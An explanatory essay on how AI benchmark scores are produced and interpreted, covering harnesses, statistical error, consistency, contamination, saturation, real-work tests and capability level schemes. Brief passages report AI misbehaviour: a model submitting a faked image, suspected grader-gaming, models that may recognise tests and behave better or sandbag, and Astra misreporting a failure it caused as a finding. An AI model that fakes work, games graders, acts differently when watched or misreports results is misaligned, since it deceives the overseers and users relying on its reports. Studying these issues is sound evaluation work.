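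ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to show how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. This fits the network's rule, since ARC Prize kept the games and scoring the same and varied only the generation. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results, clearly labelled.

The labels matter because people use the scores to support larger claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI relied on the 99.9% when it declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that ARC Prize made no such declaration. The headline is only partly right, because the adapter gave Astra access to its own earlier reasoning but the model still had to work out the games. A customer who uses Astra with those features would learn more from the 99.9%. But it would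 be wrong to compare that figure with another model's Standard score and attribute the difference to the models.

### Whether the harness changes the ranking

Astra's gap is unusually large, but the harness matters for other models too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models, but an undisclosed change of harness could easily produce gains that large.

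A better harness does not always raise every model's score equally, so the choice of harness may change the ranking. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in two harnesses and found that neither harness was consistently better. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. The model qwen3.8-flash-next came first when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and last when it could reach the policy only through search (82.1%). The evidence that harnesses affected the models differently was suggestive (p = 0.07), and the margins of error of models next to each other in the ranking overlapped.

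However, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three leading models kept the same order in three harness settings on AI research tasks. The harness mainly affected how much each model's results varied between runs. Perhaps changing the harness reorders only models of similar strength. Figures from another benchmark, cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), are consistent with this. One model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8.

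Part of a harness effect may reflect how well the harness was connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison in which one harness's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a full adapter to the benchmark replaced a minimal one. The paper's main criticism is that most harness comparisons rely on single runs, which can't show how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. Its own repeated runs found real effects, but only for particular pairings of model and harness, and the direction of the effect depended on the model.

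### How much of a difference is chance

NIST's February 2026 report on the statistics of benchmarks, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy across similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. The best estimate may be 90% for both, but their margins of error differ.

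Suppose a model gets 178 of 198 science questions right, or about 90%, and gets exactly the same ones right every time. Its benchmark accuracy has no run-to-run error, because a hundred more runs would produce the same score. But another 198 questions of the same kind might have contained a few more that it could not answer. The standard error for the wider class is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/198) ≈ 0.021,

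or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 86% to 94%.

Now take a model that has a 90% chance of success on every question. After one run its standard error is also 2.1 points, but this time repetition helps. The general formula for generalised accuracy is

standard error = √((B + W/K)/n),

where n is the number of questions and K the number of runs on each. B is the variance between questions, which is high if the model finds some much harder than others. W is the average variance between runs on the same question. For answers that are either right or wrong, B and W add up to p(1 − p). The model that always gets the same questions right has B = 0.09 and W = 0, so its error stays at 2.1 points however often the testers repeat the test. The model with an even 90% chance has B = 0 and W = 0.09, so ten runs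 reduce its error to about 0.7 points. Real models fall somewhere in between, and testers usually need more questions as well as more runs.

The distinction can change the result of a comparison. Suppose another model, also perfectly repeatable, answers 184 of the 198 questions correctly. It gets 10 right that the earlier model, which scored 178, got wrong, and misses 4 that the earlier model got right. It is certainly better on this test, by 3 percentage points, but for the wider class of questions the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the confidence interval includes zero. Keller and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 22 leading language models. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of their publication, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

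The shop would face this problem too. If it kept back 125 questions for the final score, a result of 82% would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. A 4-point gap between the models would be weak evidence of which one would do better with next month's customers.

To get more out of the same data, Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare among AI evaluators. Such a model estimates the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every question together. In a simple version,

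ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's capability and d is the question's difficulty. With a = 2.2, an AI model has a 90% chance on a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 50% chance on a hard one (d = 2.2). The method is "mixed" because it treats the AI models as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a wider range, which allows conclusions about questions that are not on the test.

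The 22 models took three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mainly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. The analysis also showed that chemistry was particularly hard for the AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models.

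The gain in precision depends on further assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check. All these error estimates treat the test questions as a random sample of the wider class of questions. The shop could make that roughly true by drawing its questions at random from last year's messages. The writers of a science benchmark choose questions deliberately, so the 2.1-point estimate excludes any error from an unrepresentative selection. It also excludes the effect of contamination, which occurs when a model is exposed to the answers before the test.

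### Why an average can hide inconsistency

Two systems can have the same average score and fail in very different ways. In NIST's data, the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. A model tended to get the same table problem right every time or wrong every time, but its results on the same logic problem varied more between attempts.

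For a system that takes actions, consistency across repeated attempts can matter more than a few points of accuracy. Suppose a shop tests two refund agents on ten tasks, five times each. Agent A always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four, which involve made-to-measure sofas. Agent B succeeds in three of the five attempts at every task. Both average 60%, but the shop can send sofa cases to staff and let Agent A handle the rest. It can't divide the work this way with Agent B, because any refund might go wrong.

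*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures this difference as outcome consistency. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A scores 1 and Agent B only 0.04. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs are also rather few. An agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because five tosses can never split evenly.

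The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of general assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The researchers ran every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness from the choice of words, but the results still varied. Small differences in how busy servers do the arithmetic can change an answer.

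Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Overall reliability combines consistency with robustness and how well an agent's confidence matches its performance. It improved only slightly over the 24 months, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

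Agents coped well with broken tools but were often sensitive to wording. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". A benchmark that asks each question in only one way can therefore favour a model that happens to handle that wording well, even if every model gets the same prompts.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness, and the researchers acknowledge that another harness might change them. *Beyond Final Scores* supports this concern, since it found that the harness had its largest effect on stability. Errors in the test can also distort reliability scores. If an answer key is wrong, for example, an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found faults in the other 24.

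In their comment on AI 800-2, the Princeton researchers urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They objected that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when repetition is also essential for measuring consistency. Cost is still a serious obstacle to repeating long tasks. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at maximum effort and in the cheaper of the two harnesses, would cost about $87,000.

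## From a benchmark score to a claim about capability

Repeated runs in a documented harness can show that a model reliably scores 90% on a test. That result is not enough to assign the model a level such as "expert", because the level covers far more than the questions on the test.

Suppose the developer of the furniture shop's new model advertises "expert-level customer service" because the model scored 90% on a public benchmark. The claim follows from the score only if four things are true.

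1. The questions represent the ability. Together they cover what an expert in customer service has to do, in roughly the right proportions.
2. The model had not seen the questions or their answers before the test.
3. The model earned its marks by using the ability and did not find a shortcut.
4. The result carries over to real work, with real customers and the shop's own software.

A buyer who is 90% confident in each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% confident that all four hold (0.9⁴). Protecting one premise can also make another harder to check, as with the NSA's secret benchmark.

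### Whether the questions represent the ability

Many benchmark authors do not make clear what they are trying to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a systematic review of construct validity by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, draws on 29 expert reviewers' examination of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. About half of the benchmarks targeted abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them. Only 16% came with statistical tests or margins of error for comparing models, and 27% relied on convenience sampling, that is, on questions that were easy to get, for instance from existing exams.

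The review illustrates the danger with AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The competition bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that students can handle on paper. A model may do well on such questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so a high score on AIME is poor evidence that it can do arithmetic in general.

Bean and colleagues want benchmark creators to define the ability they are testing, choose tasks that represent it, analyse the errors and explain why the benchmark measures what they say it does. They sampled published academic benchmarks, so developers' private tests may be better or worse. A benchmark without a definition could happen to measure the intended ability, but its users would have no way of knowing.

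A simpler problem with claims about "professional work" is that benchmarks cover few professions. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations and finds that only 208 have even one task with five or more benchmark questions. Coverage is good in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and poor among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor sells expert-made data to AI developers, so it benefits if they notice gaps. The map also counts only public agent benchmarks that top models have not yet mastered, which makes coverage look thinner than it is. Still, a system could get the top score on all 29 benchmarks without being tested on most kinds of work.

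A benchmark need not cover the whole economy if its authors say what they left out. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 206 professional tasks from fields including chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan and colleagues omitted government and real estate because they wanted to follow the most advanced models in the fields where those models would be worth the most. The construct is clear, but a top score on GDPx does not support the wider claim that a model is best at office work.

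### Whether the model had seen the questions

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. Suppose a model can answer 60% of unseen questions of a certain kind but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It will score about 70%, since it gets all of the memorised questions right and 60% of the others. The score alone doesn't show that the extra ten points came from memorisation.

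NIST designed its blind-testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), to rule this out. NIST invites data providers to submit an original dataset that others cannot access, with a task to perform on it, and model providers to submit models (NIST, 2026). It then runs the models on the data with common metrics and scoring. The hospital could in principle contribute its labelled X-rays and learn how leading models perform on them, without running the test itself. NIST protects both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

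The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the tests use data on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures studied for quantum computing), genomics and events in videos. All three are image-analysis tasks. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the video test under public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests in four phases, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

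AITE gives strong protection against contamination, but so far it does little for representation. A model that can read an image of a quantum dot may be unable to detect a collapsed lung. NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, though it thinks some generalisation may become possible once there are many more datasets.

Withholding the data makes the evaluation less open. NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, identify the dataset, task and metric, and give the margin of error, but outsiders will not be able to check the questions for wrong answers or ambiguous wording, which are common. The Princeton researchers could leave out τ-bench's faulty airline tasks only because earlier researchers had been able to examine them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and reviews benchmarks, verified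 one benchmark in a batch of reviews published in October, judged three flawed, and lacked the information to reach a verdict on four more. NIST and the data provider must themselves find any faults in AITE's questions. They could make the evaluation more open by letting outside reviewers inspect a sample in confidence, or by publishing a dataset once they stop using it.

Another remedy is to test on something too new for the model to have studied. Epoch first tested GPT-6 Astra on Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that is nearly ten years old and that players have discussed at length online. Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting. Epoch then tested it on the sequel, which came out in 2026, and Astra won 35%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier (top human players win an estimated 95% of games, against 85% in the original), so the rise does not show that Astra plays the new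 game better. But if Astra had relied mainly on remembered advice about the old game, its results should have fallen sharply in the new one. Mantell and Stewart conclude only that the original scores "didn't come solely from prior knowledge".

### Shortcuts and recognised tests

A model can earn marks on unfamiliar questions without having the ability being tested, as the X-ray classifier did when it looked for chest drains. In free-form work, this often happens because the grader accepts something it should have rejected. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects, such as 3D design. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked image that GPT-5.5 submitted for one of them. To notice the fake, a grader had to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry. An AI judge will not do this if, like the system it is marking, it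 cannot reliably operate the design software.

Other evidence suggests that AI judges are useful but imperfect. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval, its benchmark of tasks from many occupations. According to the Center for AI Safety, the grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. That average gap might not matter if the errors were random, but a model trained against similar graders may learn what they miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something like this of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader will value but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, which evaluators could check by seeing whether human and AI graders disagree more about Astra than about other models.

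Models may also recognise a test from its wording or artificial set-up, which weakens conclusions about how they ordinarily behave. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what they are authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, and 0% for Astra. Astra may simply be better behaved, or it may have recognised the tests. If a model overstepped in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised 95% of tests, testers would see it overstep in only 0.5% of trials.

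Recognising a test matters less for claims about what a model can do, because a model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. The model could deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging, and its score would then understate its capability.

### What a saturated test still shows

A test that is representative, secret and hard to cheat can still stop being useful for comparing the best models. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June 2026, and Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. It had revised the problems since the launch, so the first and last scores come from slightly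 different tests, but the revision could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

Astra's result is still an achievement even though the benchmark is now saturated, because it answered nearly all of a set of problems that almost every model had failed to solve fourteen months earlier. Evidence from outside the benchmark also supports the wider claim that Astra is capable of advanced mathematics. OpenAI reports that it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, which is better evidence for a claim about research ability than answering set problems.

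Tier 4 is saturated, so it can no longer separate the leading models. The next model can beat Astra by at most 2.4 points, even if it is vastly better at mathematics. Evaluators can still use the test to compare smaller or cheaper models, track how the cost of a given score falls, and check that an update has not made a model worse. A level scheme could keep Tier 4 as an entry condition for a lower class, but would need a harder test to define the top class.

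Making a test harder for people may not make it harder for models. Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath's three easier tiers and almost exactly the same on Tier 4. Under a scheme that used the tiers as capability levels, the model would have performed about equally well at every level.

Games are easier to make harder than other tests, because their designers have already built in several difficulty settings. Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire at the base difficulty, which leaves almost no room for improvement, but it won only 17% at the hardest setting, far below the estimated 85% for top human players. For other tests, evaluators have to keep writing new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who test models on AI research and software tasks at the evaluation organisation METR, warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these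 capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Replacing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test informative, but it also lowers the average score. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task from its test of office work because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If evaluators drop every task once models master it, scores can stay flat for years while the models improve a great deal.

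### Whether the result carries over to real work

By early 2026, leading models matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI had built with hundreds of experts to resemble real work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) contrasted this result with the limited economic effects of AI at the time. It explained that benchmark designers want to run their tests quickly, often and automatically, so they choose well-specified tasks with a clear end. Real work involves missing information, partly stated requests and colleagues who change their minds.

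Muted economic effects are weak evidence on their own, since companies can take years to adopt a tool that works well. A more direct reason for caution is that GDPval measured individual tasks, while a job consists of many. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* makes this point about an early round in which experts, judging blind, narrowly preferred the human answers to the AI ones. For example, an AI assistant may write an excellent reply to a complaint, but a shop employee also has to notice that six complaints this week concern the same delivery driver.

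The scoring rule also affects what a score means. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent succeeds only if it delivers a whole project. Scale AI reported that the best agent at launch did this for 2.5% of projects. Of the failures, 45.6% were below the professional standard a client would accept, and 35.7% included incomplete or unusable deliverables, such as truncated videos and empty folders. Agents have improved significantly since then, but the early results show that a system can do many of the steps in a project and still be far from finishing it.

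### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has measured this gap by giving models its own employees' work. It began in February with three tasks, including writing an article and publishing it online, and AI failed all of them. By October it was using 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

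The score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies, using the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, both 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. Suppose a research report has to satisfy 20 items and a model satisfies 13. The model scores 65%, but it would score zero if only finished reports counted. The missing items may also be the hard ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that could be run.

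Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful evaluator would have read the transcripts and found the fault in the set-up.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on the November round, which covered six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch graded their work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, but in analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a further reason not to let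 models grade their own work.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anyone choosing between them by the index would have expected work of similar quality.

In October, Anthropic's model again did better on Epoch's tasks than its index score would suggest. Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra on the tasks, but was then three points behind it on the index, at 166 to 169. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so three points represent about eleven weeks of progress.

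This may be partly because an overall score hides different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Fable 5.1 by two points on the index, but Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed by three points in software engineering. Benchmark questions also tend to have checkable answers, while Epoch's graders considered, for example, whether a chart was too cluttered to read. In October, models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

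However, the study is small. The October round had 11 tasks, and if one model had scored 50 points higher on each of two tasks, its average would have risen by nine points. With one attempt per task, luck could explain some of the gap. The standard is also Epoch's own, and a designer's work that suits Epoch's house style might not suit the furniture shop. Epoch's researchers limit their October conclusion accordingly, saying that models cannot yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch".

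Another benchmark of professional work, GDPx, reverses the order. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it, and Mowshowitz describes the model as substantially ahead of Fable 5.2, with gains mainly in science-heavy fields. Both results can be correct, because Epoch's charts and research reports have little in common with chip design or materials science. A buyer would do better to ask which benchmark's tasks are more like their own work, rather than which model is better at "real work". Neither set of tasks closely resembles the shop's work, so the shop would need to run its own trial.

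Work that fails Epoch's standard may still save a person time, which neither study measures. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that does. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment let METR attribute the difference to the model more confidently than if people had chosen their own. But the pilot covers a single task with an easily measured outcome, the program's running time in seconds, so it cannot show how much the newer model would help a designer or a customer-service team.

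## What a level of intelligence is

METR's pilot supports a claim about a single task, but a level such as "expert" summarises results on many tasks in one word. Whoever assigns the level has to decide how to weigh the good results against the bad ones.

### The parts of a level scheme

Two people who apply a level scheme to the same test results should arrive at the same level. For that, the scheme needs four parts:

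- an ordering of the classes, so that everyone agrees "expert" is above "competent";
- an entry condition for each class, such as outperforming 90% of people;
- a rule for combining scores, for systems that meet the condition on some abilities but not on others;
- a reference group, meaning the people with whom testers compare the system.

In symbols, suppose a system outperforms x₁% of the reference group on one ability, x₂% on another, and so on for m abilities. A rule f turns these figures into one score, and each level k has a threshold tₖ. The system's level is the highest k for which

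f(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) ≥ tₖ.

Changing the reference group can matter as much as changing the threshold. A chess program that beats half of all tournament players also beats nearly all adults, because most adults hardly play. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Two evaluators who make these choices differently can assign a system different levels even if they agree about everything it did.

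### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one of the most cited schemes. They wanted to give researchers and policymakers a common language, as the levels of driving automation did for cars. They use AGI to mean, roughly, a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them.

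1. Judge what a system can do, not the process behind it. It need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Consider both performance and generality.
3. Require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps it from doing so.
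5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Define stages along the way, not just a finishing line.

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems along two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The scheme has only two classes of generality, narrow for systems with a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A separate scale describes how much autonomy people give a system.

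| Level | Entry condition | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowds of online workers (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
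| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms all people | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The reference group is unskilled people at level 1, skilled adults at levels 2 to 4, and everyone at level 5.

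The leading language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but Morris and colleagues placed them at Emerging overall because they performed at that level on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Mathematics has since become one of the leading models' strongest subjects, so the abilities that hold systems back can change within three years.

Morris and colleagues acknowledged that their placements were rough estimates. They rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but the level requires a comparison with skilled adults, presumably illustrators in this case. They added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

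Some systems are also hard to classify as narrow or general. The hospital's X-ray classifier is clearly narrow, but the furniture shop's assistant uses a general-purpose model for a narrow job, so its class depends on whether one classifies the model or the whole system.

### Why the steps are not equal distances

Levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the size of the gaps between them. Places in a race work the same way, since the winner may finish one second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of third place.

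Even for a single ability, the relative size of the steps between levels depends on how they are measured. The step from Competent to Expert (level 2 to 3) covers 40 percentile points, while the step from Expert to Virtuoso (3 to 4) covers only 9. If the ability follows a bell curve among skilled adults, the steps are about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations, so the higher step is only slightly smaller. One in two skilled adults reaches Competent, one in ten reaches Expert and one in a hundred reaches Virtuoso. The lower step therefore makes the achievement five times rarer and the higher step makes it ten times rarer, so by this measure the higher step is twice as large. None of these measures shows how much work either step would take a developer.

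A system that rises from level 1 to 2 in one year and from 2 to 3 in the next has therefore not necessarily improved at a steady pace. Averaging levels does not make sense either. A company that uses one level 2 system and one level 4 system does not have the equivalent of two level 3 systems.

### What the scheme left open

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark. They left open which tasks make up generality, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They were also unsure whether the people in the comparison should be allowed to use tools, including AI. Since nobody can list every task a general system might do, they wanted a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding to.

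The missing proportion is the most serious gap, because without it there is no definite rule for combining scores. In the main text, Morris and colleagues require a minimum performance over "most" tasks, but in a footnote they expect the proportion to be "very high", though probably below 100%. Elsewhere, they say that testers can rule a system out by finding several tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. These conditions can conflict, because a system that passes 60 tasks out of 100 has passed most of them, but its 40 failures could be enough to rule it out.

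### Nine strong abilities and one weak one

Suppose testers measure ten abilities, and a system scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on nine of them and at the 30th on the tenth. Its level depends on the rule for turning the ten scores into a single rating.

| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | 88.5 | Competent |
| Weakest ability | 30 | Emerging |
| Most abilities | Nine of ten at 95 | Expert |

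Under "most abilities", the system's level depends on what proportion counts as "most", though no proportion makes it Competent. The system is Expert if the scheme requires 90% of abilities or less, but drops two levels to Emerging if the scheme requires 95%, because the weak ability then counts.

The mean has a different problem because percentiles are themselves ordinal. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above average and the 30th is 0.52 below. The mean of the ten scores in those units is 1.43, which corresponds to the 92nd percentile and makes the system Expert. Averaging the percentiles directly is also reasonable, but it gives a different level.

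The right rule depends on the purpose. The mean suits a developer who wants to know whether each new version is better overall, without one bad result hiding progress elsewhere. The "most abilities" rule suits a buyer who can give people the tasks the system does badly, as the shop could by sending sofa refunds to staff.

The weakest ability matters when a system works unsupervised on a job that needs all ten. If the refund agent is weakest at checking who the customer is, it may pay an impostor, however well it writes letters. A government worried about cyberattacks would look at the strongest relevant ability instead, since a system that is brilliant at breaking into networks is dangerous even if it cannot draw. Morris and colleagues similarly warned that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning.

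In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to a test that gives ten abilities 10% each, because a system that cannot store anything in long-term memory loses only ten points. Reynolds would keep the mean but give more weight to abilities that are central to human intelligence. But the paper's illustrative weights assign long-term storage only 7%, so a system with full marks in everything else would rise from 90 to 93. Any weighted mean lets strengths make up for a missing ability, and only some kind of minimum requirement prevents this. Reynolds also proposes separate tests of whether a system retains what it has learned between sessions, which would reveal the missing long-term memory.

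### The case for a single label

A single label is still attractive because few buyers or legislators want to study ten scores. The argument for it is that testers can rank systems on each ability and that abilities rise together, so the label predicts how a system will do on untested tasks.

Systems can usually be ranked on a single ability, at least within the human range. Levels based on human percentiles can't separate two systems that both outperform everyone, however different they are. Ranking whole systems is harder. One system is better than another under any sensible rule if it does at least as well on every ability and better on some, but when each is better at something, the order depends on the rule. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, each beat the other on a different set of professional tasks.

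The claim that abilities rise together comes from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor. According to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), this factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's test scores.

To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat models as the people taking the tests. A common method, principal component analysis, puts every benchmark on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. With K benchmarks, its share of the variation is λ/K, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be

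(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

If twelve benchmarks had correlations of only 0.5 with each other, the main component would therefore account for 54% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks and a λ of 9.53, so the main component accounted for 79% of the variation.

Most such studies report a strong general factor. The exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one dominant factor each. The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

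| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors, 33% by the largest |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are settings of the same model) | 12 | 79% |

The three-factor result is weak evidence against a general factor. It rests on 29 early models, the statistical fit was poor, and the three factors were positively correlated. The larger studies are convincing evidence that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. However, Ilić and Gignac caution that the general factor may have been inflated because their tests covered a narrower range of abilities than human intelligence tests, with nothing on spatial ability.

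### Why scores rise together

In a group of children aged 4 to 16, height, vocabulary and running speed rise together because all three increase with age. A general factor would appear in the data, but it would barely help predict which of two ten-year-olds runs faster. The same may be true of AI models, since newer and larger ones tend to be better at everything.

When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu adjusted for release date and found that the general factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 75% to 60%, though the margin of error included no fall. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often a stand-in for model size. That seems too strong as a complete explanation, because the general factor's correlation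 with the number of parameters was only 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data. A substantial factor probably remains after adjusting for size and date, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest. This remainder is the part that matters to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

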